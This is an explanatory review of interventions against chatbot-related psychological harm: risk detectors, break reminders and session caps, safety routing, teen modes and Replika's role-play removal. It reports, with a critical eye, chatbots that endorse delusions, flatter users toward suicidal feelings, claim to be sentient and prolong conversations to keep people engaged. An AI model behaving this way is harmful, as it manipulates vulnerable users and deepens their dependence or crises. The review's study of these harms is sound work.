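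*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) describes a study of chat logs from 19 users who had all reported psychological harm. The logs contained 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person, and over 45% of the messages had delusional content. Conversations tended to continue when the chatbot endorsed a delusion or expressed romantic interest. A classifier that judged each message separately would have had thousands of chances to flag these users, but it could not have shown whether they were getting worse.

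OpenAI says its safeguards need strengthening in long conversations. In May 2026, it described "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over several messages. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries, so they seem to have little downside for ordinary users. But the work covers only self-harm and harm to others, not delusions or emotional dependence.

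Following people for weeks also reduces their privacy, because the company must keep and analyse a long record of their most private conversations. Even a complete record doesn't reveal someone's state of mind. Morrin and colleagues point out that two people can write much the same thing in very different mental states, and that some of the patients at highest risk say the least. They want researchers to ask users how certain they feel about their beliefs, whether they would consider evidence against them, and how they slept. This research is sensible, but nobody has yet shown that judging weeks of conversation predicts harm better than judging individual messages.

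### What hospital records show

A company can't tell whether a flag was right without knowing what happened to the user afterward. Hospital records are one place to look. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (October 2026), Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI. The notes covered 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The researchers kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the notes that remained.

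They found 73 patients. According to the notes, chatbot use had made psychosis worse in 28 of them. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and the other 17 had used chatbots in ordinary ways, such as looking for recipes.

Of the 28 whose psychosis had got worse, 17 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 ordinary users. A company that asked people whether they had ever had psychosis would have missed most of the 28. The chatbot seemed to worsen existing or emerging symptoms in 18 of them, and to set off symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Clinicians and researchers made these judgements from written notes, without the conversations, so the judgements can't establish causation.

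The figure of 28 patients out of 215,712, or 0.013%, is almost certainly too low. Patients don't always mention chatbots, clinicians don't always ask or write down the answer, and a keyword search misses notes that use other words. The study also left out everyone without a psychosis diagnosis, including patients who were emotionally dependent or suicidal. People who recover without seeing a psychiatrist, or die before they see one, don't appear in the records.

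Bergson and colleagues write that their figure agrees with OpenAI's 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania. The comparison means very little, because OpenAI's figure covers a single week and includes cases with any cause, while Bergson's team covered more than three years and counted only mental health patients who, according to their notes, got worse because of a chatbot.

### How many flags are right

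Even a very accurate detector makes many mistakes when it looks for something rare. Its sensitivity is the share of at-risk people it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else it leaves alone. Suppose that 0.15% of users are at risk, in line with the estimates from OpenAI for suicidal planning and for emotional attachment. Suppose also that a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. These two figures are invented for the example. Among a million users:

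1. There are 1,500 people at risk. The detector flags 1,350 of them and misses 150.
2. There are 998,500 people not at risk. The detector wrongly flags 1% of them, which is 9,985.
3. It flags 11,335 people in total, and only 1,350 of those flags, or about 12%, are right.

If ChatGPT ran this detector on its 1.2 billion weekly users, it would wrongly flag about 12 million people a week. Some users would be more likely to be wrongly flagged than others. A novelist writing a book about suicide, for example, could be flagged every week.

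There are two main ways to do better, shown here per million people screened:

| Detector | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Specificity raised to 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| Used only on a group in which 5% are at risk | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |

The last row supports combining signals. For example, if at-risk users turned out to be much more common among people whose use has risen sharply, a company could run the classifier only on that group. It would then miss at-risk users whose use had stayed the same.

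Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens to the people flagged. There are about 7.4 false flags for every correct one, so a response is worthwhile only if it helps each at-risk person more than 7.4 times as much as it harms each person flagged by mistake. A reminder to take a break could easily pass this test, since a person who doesn't need it loses a few seconds. Showing a crisis line number to someone who may be suicidal could also pass easily.

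A lockout would probably fail. Almost 10,000 people per million would lose a tool they use for work, study or company, and some of the 1,350 who really were at risk might be worse off without it. The same detector can therefore be accurate enough for a reminder but not for a lockout. Trained staff could check each case before a company locks anyone out, but they would have to read the private conversations of those 10,000 people.

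## Session limits and break reminders

A break reminder does so little harm that a company can show one to everyone in a long conversation without working out who is at risk. Stricter limits burden users more and need better evidence. Both reminders and limits reduce time spent with the chatbot without changing its replies, so they can help only when that time is part of the problem.

### Kinds of session limit

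| Limit | What happens | Why it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissible reminder | A message suggests a break, and the user can close it | The user had lost track of time |
| Forced pause | The chatbot stops replying for some minutes | The user has time to think before carrying on |
| Self-set cap | The user chooses a daily limit in advance | A decision made calmly still holds later, when stopping is harder |
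| Company-set cap | The company fixes the limit, sometimes because a law requires it | It doesn't depend on the user wanting to stop |

The theory behind forced pauses comes from gambling. Mark Griffiths, whose checklist researchers use for behavioural addictions, recommended that gambling sites interrupt play for at least five minutes after an hour. Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2021) give his reasons in *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*. Gamblers often fail to keep to their own limits, and long, unbroken play can put them into a trance-like state, which a pause might end. Someone deep in a role-play with a chatbot may be in a similar state, though nobody has shown this.

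A limit that users set themselves suits a goal of moderation, but it only helps people who want to cut down. A limit set by the company also reaches people who don't, though the same limit has to suit a lonely teenager, a novelist and a programmer who works with a chatbot all day.

### ChatGPT's break reminders

ChatGPT has shown break reminders since August 2025. In OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the sample pop-up reads, "You've been chatting a while — is this a good time for a break?" The user can press "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful", neither of which offers to end the conversation. OpenAI didn't say how long a session must last before the reminder appears, and said it would keep adjusting the timing.

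The idea of break reminders was several months old by then. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that it came out of OpenAI's four-week trial with MIT, in which the heaviest users had the worst outcomes on average. The company's safety researchers suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions, but weren't sure how hard to press the product team. According to three employees, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the suggestion was set aside until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

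The sceptics were partly right, because the study provided almost no evidence about very long sessions. But weak evidence is enough reason to try something as easy to add as a reminder, especially for a company that could have tested it on a random group of users.

OpenAI does not appear to have published any such result since. Fortune mentions the reminders alongside a 65% reduction in the rate of undesirable replies in mental health conversations, but that figure measures ChatGPT's replies, not whether people take breaks. Other chatbot research is only loosely related. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a two-week field study of warnings inside chatbot conversations, but these were about the chatbot's behaviour, such as excessive agreement or confidence, rather than how long people had been chatting.

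### Laws on reminders and time limits

California was early to require break reminders. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026), the state's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to remind users to take a break at least every three hours if the operator knows they are minors. The same reminder must include the fact that the chatbot isn't human.

Hardly any teenagers would ever see a reminder that appears after three hours of continuous use, because less than 2% of them talk to ChatGPT for that long at a stretch. A teenager who opened the app twenty times a day for ten minutes each time wouldn't see one either. China's 2026 rules on humanlike AI services require a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use, and they cover adults too.

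Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, count twelve state laws that require a companion chatbot to disclose that it is an AI, including laws in Oregon and Washington that take effect in January 2027. Some of the twelve require the chatbot to repeat the notice during long conversations. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, doubts that this helps much. Her organisation, the research institute Data & Society, interviewed people who used chatbots for emotional support. They generally knew that they weren't talking to a human, and found comfort in the chatbot anyway. The notice might still work as an interruption, but then suggesting a break would make more sense.

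California's legislators have since gone much further for minors. In September 2026, the governor signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. It passed 39 to 0 in one chamber and 64 to 4 in the other, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*. OpenAI also supported the law, Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

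The text of the law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), replaces SB 243's rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminder. From July 2027, the following will apply:

- A minor can spend at most one hour in a single continuous session and two hours a day in total.
- Only a parent can change these limits. If no parent's account is linked to the child's, the limits stay as they are.
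- A company that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the same protections to everyone, so some adults will face the caps as well.
- The company must take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return frequently.

The average teenager's use of ChatGPT is far below either cap, so the law should mainly affect heavy users. They are the right people to worry about, but no trial shows that one hour or two hours is the right limit for them. The law's definitions also don't specify how long a child must stay away before starting a new session, and gambling research suggests that this detail matters a great deal.

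### Forced breaks in gambling

Norsk Tipping, Norway's state gambling company, makes online players take a 90-second break after an hour of continuous gambling. Hopfgartner's team used this rule to run the first randomised experiment on forced breaks with real gamblers. For five weeks in 2020, they assigned 21,129 players to breaks of different lengths and measured how soon each player gambled again after the break ended.

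| Length of forced break | Median wait afterwards | Slowest quarter waited at least |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 9.1 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 39.9 minutes |

After a 90-second break, the typical player resumed gambling in about half a minute. A 15-minute break worked better, and after a quarter of these breaks, players stayed away for well over half an hour longer than required. Hopfgartner and colleagues take this as support for 15-minute breaks.

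The study provides stronger evidence that long breaks interrupt sessions than that they reduce gambling. The researchers did not report whether players with longer breaks gambled less over the five weeks, or whether they gambled on another site during the break. Players bet about 20% less in the hour after a break than in the hour before it, but the drop was about the same for every break length. This is probably because an hour of non-stop gambling is unusually heavy, so players tend to bet less afterward with or without a break.

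Adding a log-out button to the pop-up lengthened the wait before players came back by 24%, though for a typical player that was only several seconds. ChatGPT's reminder could easily have a button that closes the app. Showing players how much they had won or lost that day made no clear difference to when they came back.

An earlier study of the same company, *The effects of a mandatory play break on subsequent gambling* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2019), shows how hard it is to judge breaks without random assignment. It compared sessions that a break had ended with similar sessions that had stopped just short of an hour. People whose sessions ended in a break came back sooner and bet more. The researchers thought this was probably because the heaviest gamblers were the ones who reached the hour, not because the break had backfired. A chatbot company would have the same problem if it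 compared users who saw a reminder with users who didn't.

Some evidence suggests that breaks can backfire. In *Breaks in Play*, Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues (2015) had 141 university students play simulated blackjack for 15 minutes, then randomly assigned them no break, a three-minute break or an eight-minute break. Students who had to take a break craved the game more than those who didn't, and the eight-minute group craved it most. One theory is that interrupting a habit creates an unpleasant tension that only finishing it relieves. The very profitable phone game Candy Crush makes players wait when they run out of lives and sells them a way to skip the wait.

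The students were not gambling real money, and 15 minutes is not a long session. In Norway, longer breaks didn't make people return faster or bet more, as stronger craving presumably would. The two results don't contradict each other, though, because nobody asked the Norwegian players how they felt, and longer breaks could have increased their craving without making them gamble more.

What people do during a break may also matter. *Effect of within-session breaks in play on responsible gambling behaviour* (2019) reports that breaks requiring gamblers' active participation slowed their play more than breaks in which they only waited. Before users continue, a chatbot might ask what they still want to get done. Blaszczynski's team also recommended combining breaks with a warning or personal feedback, although feedback on winnings and losses had little effect in Norway.

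A long wait could also feel harsher in a conversation than at a slot machine. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) considered withholding a chatbot's replies for a long time but dropped the idea as disproportionate and likely to feel like a punishment. They wanted people to think harder rather than stop, and they accept that long delays might suit a product designed to discourage use.

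### Limits that people set for themselves

The best evidence for self-set time limits comes from phones. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) randomly gave some of about 2,000 American smartphone users a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. Using it was optional, and most people who had it could postpone a limit once they reached it, some only after a wait. Over 12 weeks, people with the tool spent 22 fewer minutes a day (about 16% less) on social media, web browsers and YouTube than those without it.

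That is a useful effect for something free and voluntary, and it lasted three months, whereas people often abandon such tools within days. Paying people to cut down had a larger effect, reducing use by 56 minutes a day, and some of the reduction remained after the payments ended. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, which would explain why many people welcome a limit on their own behaviour.

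Gambling limits have a more mixed record. In *Limit Your Time, Gamble Responsibly* (2014), a small laboratory experiment, Kim and colleagues found that people were more likely to set a time limit, and gambled for less time, when a pop-up asked them to consider one. *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* (Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring, 2019) tested prompts to set a deposit limit in a randomized trial with 4,328 customers of a Finnish gambling site. The prompts persuaded more people to set a limit, but over 90 days the prompted groups did not lose significantly less money than the unprompted group.

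The customers could pick any limit, and a limit far above what someone would have spent anyway changes nothing. A chatbot company should therefore not treat the number of users who set a cap as a measure of success. How often users reach their cap and what they do next would be more informative.

Self-set caps look most promising for emotionally dependent adults who already want to cut down. For them, a cap that takes a day to raise might work better than one they can remove with a tap, although nobody has tested either on dependent chatbot users.

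### China's gaming curfew

In 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online gaming on ordinary days and three hours on public holidays, and banned them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, Zendle and colleagues (2023) compared playing time before and after the rule, using data on more than 7 billion hours of play from over 2 billion accounts.

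The study found no fall in heavy gaming, defined as more than four hours a day on six days a week. Accounts were 1.14 times as likely to show heavy play in any given week after the rule as before it.

This does not prove that the curfew failed, because the data did not distinguish children from adults. Most of the accounts probably belonged to adults, who were exempt, so the total could hide a drop among children. The data also covered only part of the games industry. Still, if the rule had changed heavy gaming dramatically, the data should show some trace of it. Children could get around the limits by borrowing a parent's account, and some companies may not have enforced them. The study does not cover China's stricter 2021 rule, which allowed children only one hour on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

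The result suggests a weakness in Adam's Law. A cap for minors works only if the software correctly identifies them, so a teenager whom it misclassifies as an adult, or who uses an adult's account, has no cap.

### Return visits, second apps and crises

Limits on a single session are the easiest to get around, because the user can come back. This is a bigger problem if frequency of use is a better sign of dependence than session length, as it was in the survey of young Americans. Companies also have reasons to want users to return. In the same post that announced its reminders, OpenAI wrote that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits often do show this, but they would also increase if more people became dependent.

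A chatbot's manner affects how often people return. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) describes a field experiment on an AI platform in which a more personal, relationship-oriented persona increased the number of sessions by about 7% and total time by about 11%. The experiment counted a new session after 30 minutes without activity, and the results barely changed with a threshold of 60 or 90 minutes. Any law or company policy that caps session length also has to set such a threshold. If a new session starts after five minutes away, a one-hour cap does little more than prompt a short break. A daily cap handles return visits much better, so the two-hour rule is the more important half of Adam's Law.

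A short break could still help if the user started a new conversation afterward. Fortune reports that OpenAI's safeguards can "degrade" over long interactions, so a new conversation may produce safer replies than one that is already a thousand messages long. This benefit disappears if the user returns to the old conversation or if the chatbot's memory carries the problem into the new one.

The daily cap in Adam's Law counts only the chatbots under one company's control, so a teenager who has used up two hours with one company can get two more with another. Dignum, Ericson and Tucker (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists. Reducing Harm Requires Regulation*, propose time limits and daily caps but concede that users may find workarounds or turn to providers without any safeguards. A limit set on the phone could cover several apps, but not use on a laptop or a friend's phone.

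An interruption during a crisis is rarer and more serious. A timer runs out regardless of what the user is writing about, even if it is suicide. Ni and Yang's worry about safety rules that abruptly end emotional conversations applies equally to time limits, and a user may find it even colder to lose the conversation because an hour is up. The section of Adam's Law that sets the caps has no exception for a child in crisis. Another part of the law requires companies to refer suicidal children to a crisis service, so a company could at least give the referral before the cut-off.

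The assistant could also postpone the cut-off whenever a classifier detects a possible crisis, until the person has been able to reach a helpline. False alarms matter much less here than for a lockout, because a user flagged by mistake only gets some extra time. But extra time doesn't help if the chatbot handles the crisis badly, so this exception makes sense only if the replies are safe.

### Hard limits or natural endings

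Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, argue that companies should enforce quotas after which the system shuts down, particularly for vulnerable people such as teenagers who use it heavily. They expect addicted people to ignore a suggestion to stop, just as warnings on cigarettes, alcohol and betting do more to inform the public than to help those already addicted.

They also point out that companies already have the technology, since they cut off users of free plans for several hours at a quota to save money or sell subscriptions. A company that does this for commercial reasons can hardly argue that doing it for safety is impractical. However, a quota that disappears when the user pays is less like a safety measure than like the waiting periods in Candy Crush, which players can pay to skip.

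The argument that reminders are easy to ignore is convincing, especially given the Norwegian players who were back within a minute. The argument that hard limits would therefore work is weaker. Chalkidis and Søgaard rely on the premise that addiction responds mainly to abstaining from the harmful experience, which the alcohol trials do not support, and they present no trial of chatbot quotas. Hard limits make the most sense for somebody who is manic or becoming delusional. The manic user whose messages ChatGPT allegedly kept answering for 48 hours would probably have dismissed every reminder, but a forced overnight pause might have given them a chance to sleep.

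A sudden cut-off can be a shock for people who are attached to a chatbot. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026) analysed 318 posts by teenagers about relying on Character.AI, which later imposed a shrinking daily cap on minors' use. They recommend ending sessions at a natural closing point, such as the end of a scene in a story, so that users can leave without feeling thrown out.

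Their evidence only partly favours the gentle approach. Some of the teenagers stopped or cut down because they realised the harm or found more to do offline, but others did so after the company restricted the product. People who post about quitting are also not typical users, and their posts can't show whether natural endings would have worked better than cut-offs. Finding that out would take a trial, and none has been done.

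A conversation also can't end naturally if the chatbot keeps prolonging it. In the interviews for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that finished every turn with a question. One man told his companion that he felt down, talked about it and felt better. The companion then asked him to describe the feeling further and said it had all the time in the world for him. Another companion asked its user, as he left for school, to tell it all about his day that night.

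*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chat logs of 19 users who reported psychological harm. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After a message in which the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, it was more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and users who were already absorbed may have prompted the chatbot to write such messages. But the findings suggest that some sessions run long because of what the chatbot writes, which a timer doesn't change.

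Companies could start by letting people leave when they try to. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found explicit farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, and in more than half of those with highly engaged users. A company that waited for a goodbye would therefore miss most conversations but catch many of the ones that matter most. The paper warns that companies can detect farewells and use them to keep people talking, though they could just as easily have the assistant say goodbye.

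If the user doesn't say goodbye, the chatbot could wind the conversation down as the limit approaches. Oduro recommends similar "downshifts", in which a chatbot becomes less engaging after a certain time. Under Adam's Law, for example, a company could have its chatbot stop asking follow-up questions and bring any story to a close after 50 minutes, so that the 60-minute cap would interrupt few teenagers mid-scene.

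## Restricting what the assistant will do

Mode restrictions, which limit what an assistant will do, suit problems that come from its replies, such as repeatedly endorsing a delusion, so a session limit can't fix them. The main risk is relational discontinuity, a break in the user's relationship with the assistant, because the company may remove the function the user cared about most.

| Restriction | What triggers it | What the user sees | Harm it might reduce |
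|---|---|---|---|
| Routing to another model | Software detects distress or an emotional topic | A reply in a different style, often without notice | Replies that worsen a crisis or a delusion |
| No romantic or sexual role-play | A rule for everyone, or only for likely minors | The chatbot declines or changes the subject | Sexual content for minors, romantic attachment |
| No memory or personas | A parent's setting or a company rule | The chatbot forgets, or a familiar character is gone | Attachment to one particular companion |
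| Teen mode | The user's stated or estimated age | Several of these limits at once | Content and relationships unsuitable for the user's age |

### Replika's removal of erotic role-play

Replika is a companion app in which people talk to a character of their own. Paying subscribers could make the character a romantic partner and engage in erotic role-play. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika tightened its age checks and, without warning, removed erotic role-play for all users worldwide, so characters that had flirted back now replied, "let's change the subject".

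In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) treated the change as a natural experiment. They took 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023 and compared those from before and after the day of the Italian order.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
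| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update in June 2023, so the removal probably explains the rise. The researchers also read 100 of the posts that their software had classified as sad. In 60, people linked their sadness to changes in their Replika, and in 40 they wrote as if they had lost it. Forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

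This is good evidence that the removal upset a lot of people, but not of how many were harmed or how badly. Unhappy users are more likely to post, and a phrase such as "I feel alone" was enough to count as a mention of mental health problems. The negative posts continued until the data ended, nearly a month later, so the distress may have lasted longer. Because Replika gave no notice, the study can't separate the effect of losing the function from the shock of losing it suddenly.

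De Freitas and colleagues explain the reaction as a loss of identity, meaning that users no longer felt they were talking to the same character. They tested this by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate how much they would mourn their original companion, on a scale from 0 to 100:

- If the companion stayed the same, the average was 8.
- If it turned cold and rejected them, the average was 51.
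- If it turned cold but they could go back to the old version, the average was 39.

Being able to go back to the earlier version helped, but most of the loss remained. Replika offered existing users this choice in late March, about seven weeks after the removal. In a similar experiment with 302 people, even an update that only made the companion better at understanding language raised mourning from 14 to 21. A company that replaces a model with a better one therefore can't assume that attached users will welcome it. The participants only imagined the update, though, and may have misjudged how they would feel about a real one.

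*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a later comparison between Replika's change and OpenAI's move from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Both caused a backlash, but Replika users wrote with more sadness and more often described a total loss of their companion. After both changes, people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to more often showed signs of poor mental health and a wish for the old version. A restriction can therefore seriously affect the few users who are attached, even if it is trivial for most.

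The Italian complaint was about minors, but much of the harm fell on adults in romantic relationships with their Replikas. Limiting erotic role-play to verified adults might have protected minors without taking it away from these users.

### ChatGPT's safety routing

Routing means sending a message to a different model from the one the user picked. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) announced that conversations with signs of acute distress would be routed to a reasoning model, which spends longer working through the context before it answers. In OpenAI's tests, reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently.

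By the end of that month, a much wider range of messages could trigger a switch to another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the system may switch models when a conversation touches on "sensitive and emotional topics" (reproduced in Willison, 2025). It treats each message separately, so the user's chosen model can return for the next one. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but did not announce the switch. A user's technical review, described by The Decoder, found that harmless emotional messages and questions about the chatbot's own persona also triggered switches.

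Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that many paying subscribers were furious about routing, which they could not turn off and found hard to detect. One complained of "silent overrides" and wrote that adults deserve to choose their own model. The complaint about secrecy is stronger than the complaint about choice, because a company has good reason to stop a suicidal person from choosing a less safe model but much less reason to hide that it has done so.

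OpenAI has published several measurements comparing replies from the version of GPT-5 released in August 2025 with those from an October update, which became ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists the updated model, GPT-5 Instant, as one of the models the router sends sensitive messages to. The middle columns below give the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards in deliberately difficult test conversations.

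| Type of conversation | August model | October model | Reduction in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The clinicians' ratings are the most convincing, because they don't depend on OpenAI's automated grading. They also show a smaller improvement than some of the automated scores, though the comparison is with a different model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that the company built the new tests for mental health and emotional reliance around cases that its existing models handled badly. A different model would probably do somewhat better on such cases even if it were no better overall, so part of the rise from 27% to 92% may come from how OpenAI chose the cases.

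OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a later 50% improvement in safe replies in long test conversations where a risk of suicide or self-harm gradually became clear. It doesn't give the starting rate, so the improvement could be from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

All these figures compare models, not the effect of routing itself. If a user has chosen GPT-4o, sending a message about suicide to the updated GPT-5 should produce a better reply on average. But the benefit also depends on what share of the messages that need rerouting the router catches. OpenAI does not appear to have published that figure, or how often the router switches models unnecessarily. It hasn't reported whether rerouted users felt better, sought help or left for another product.

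The people most in need may also be hard to identify. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) tested six models against standards from support workers, and none met them in every conversation. Two Claude models met the standards in 68% to 97% of conversations when the signs of distress were concentrated, but in only 59% to 87% when the signs were scattered among ordinary talk about work or study. The gap was larger for the other models. A router that treats each message separately is likely to have the same difficulty.

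### When the tone changes in the middle of a crisis

Ni and Yang's argument against abrupt refusals also applies to routing, though less strongly because the conversation continues. A person who has just confided something painful may suddenly get a reply that sounds like somebody else. Ni and Yang describe a user who had felt "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated safety warning interrupted the conversation, leaving them distressed and isolated. This is one anonymous account, and the warning may have prevented something worse, but it illustrates the risk.

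People may also stop mentioning sadness if they learn that doing so makes the chatbot colder. The company would then lose the signals its router relies on, and the user would be more alone with the problem. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

The reply to Ni and Yang is that a familiar, comforting pattern can itself be dangerous. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o so flattering that, according to The Decoder, it affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. A person in such a conversation may have felt understood until they came to harm.

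Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, provide some evidence for this reply. They ran GPT-4o and two newer models through 14 scripted conversations, five times each, and had an AI judge score every response out of ten. Empathy scores hardly differed (8.7 for GPT-4o and 8.8 for GPT-5-mini), but crisis detection scores rose from 8.4 to 9.2. The difference was much larger at some moments. In a conversation about self-harm by a minor, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for crisis detection during the early disclosures, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8.

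The newer models were not better at everything. GPT-5-mini was more willing to give advice that should have come from a professional, and in a scenario about panic attacks it scored 7.6 for safe advice, compared with 9.7 for GPT-4o. The study relies on one automated judge, made by the researchers' own company, and GPT-5-mini is not the model OpenAI named for routing.

The empathy result is still interesting because users had protested that the newer models were cold. The judge may fail to detect something people notice. Or users may have missed a familiar manner more than they missed empathy, which would fit the Replika findings. Either way, a company that improves its safety scores can still leave attached users feeling rejected.

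Whether an abrupt change is acceptable should depend on how dangerous the chatbot's current behaviour is. If a chatbot is agreeing that a user's neighbours are spies, or missing signs that a child is self-harming, the next reply needs to be different even if the change is jarring. A lonely person who tells a chatbot that they love it is rarely in that kind of danger, so the company has time to give notice and make changes gradually. OpenAI's original trigger, acute distress, was therefore much better justified than the later one, which covered emotional topics in general.

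A company can also soften the change without leaving the dangerous pattern in place. Ni and Yang point out that a clinician may restrict a patient in crisis without abandoning them, because the clinician stays and explains. They suggest telling users about the safety rules before any crisis and explaining that limits come from the chatbot's design, not from anything the user did wrong. Users get neither the warning nor the explanation when a company switches models silently.

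### Teen modes

According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, the teen version of ChatGPT is more cautious about sexual, romantic and violent role-play, graphic violence, risky viral challenges, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting. Teenagers can't turn these restrictions off, but a parent whose account is linked to theirs may be able to. An adult whom the software has mistaken for a minor can leave the teen version by verifying their age.

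The user's stated or estimated age triggers the restrictions. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* reports that the estimate is based on when people use the product, how old their account is and what age they entered at signup.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from Reddit posts that software had classified as probably written by teenagers. Some posts complained that companions drifted into romantic or sexual roles when the user didn't want them to. Removing romance from the product fixes that problem directly, and these teenagers would lose nothing they wanted. But other posts described guilt, obligation and grief over companions that the writers knew were artificial. For these teenagers, a reminder that the chatbot isn't human would probably do little to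 soften the loss.

The minor mode of Maoxiang, a Chinese companion app from ByteDance, goes much further. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* cites a *Beijing Daily* investigation that found only four personas left in minor mode, all educational: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a classical Chinese tutor. China's rules on humanlike AI services, in force since July 2026, appear to allow something less severe. They forbid companies to offer minors virtual partners or relatives but permit other humanlike services, with a parent's consent for children under 14.

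Maoxiang's method of activating minor mode is weaker than the restrictions the mode imposes. Under Maoxiang's privacy policy, the platform "may" require age verification. Minor mode can come on when users identify themselves as underage, but otherwise the user or a guardian has to turn it on. A child who wants a virtual boyfriend has little reason to disclose their age or turn the mode on.

### Switching off memory and personas

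Memory and personas make a chatbot feel like a particular companion. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that parents would be able to disable memory and chat history on a teenager's account. In July 2026, China's two largest AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, removed the personas that users had built but kept their general assistants running.

These settings could have very different effects depending on when they start. If memory is off from the first day, a user and a chatbot have little chance to build a shared history, while switching it off after a year takes away the history they already have. Ru (2026), in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships*, proposes that people weigh some of a companion's features more than others when they judge whether it is still the same one, and that shared history may matter especially. Ru's theory is about robots and remains untested, but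 it suggests asking users what they would most hate to lose before removing anything.

Removing memory could also make a chatbot less safe if it no longer has a record that the user was suicidal last week. OpenAI's safety summaries record only serious risks, are kept for a limited time, and are separate from the memory that personalises ordinary conversations. With similar summaries, a company could remove the memory that supports a user's attachment to the chatbot and still keep the notes it needs for a crisis.

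### Whether the restricted version is a good substitute

A restricted chatbot, like methadone or a nicotine patch, works as a substitute only if it still meets the need that brought the person to it. If it doesn't, the person has little reason to keep using it.

Maoxiang's minor mode works for a fifteen-year-old who wants help with physics, but it fails one who used the app because nobody at school talks to them. That teenager is still lonely and now has only a physics teacher to talk to on the app. It may be right to deny a teenager a virtual partner, but somebody then has to help with the loneliness in another way.

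ChatGPT's teen version has a better chance of working as a substitute, since a teenager can still talk about their day with an assistant that avoids romance. For adults, Kirk and colleagues' trial gives some support for a less warm chatbot, but the researchers did not set out to recruit dependent users. Replika's users could still chat with their characters after the removal, but many of them clearly did not find what was left an adequate replacement. In one of De Freitas and colleagues' surveys, 37% of users saw their Replika as a partner.

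### Who benefits and who gets round the restriction

People with delusions probably have the most to gain from routing, because the harmful part of the conversation is the chatbot's agreement. People in suicidal crisis could gain as much if the software notices the crisis and the new model handles it well. In both cases the evidence is about better replies. No one has yet measured whether those replies benefit users, but it is reasonable to expect some benefit.

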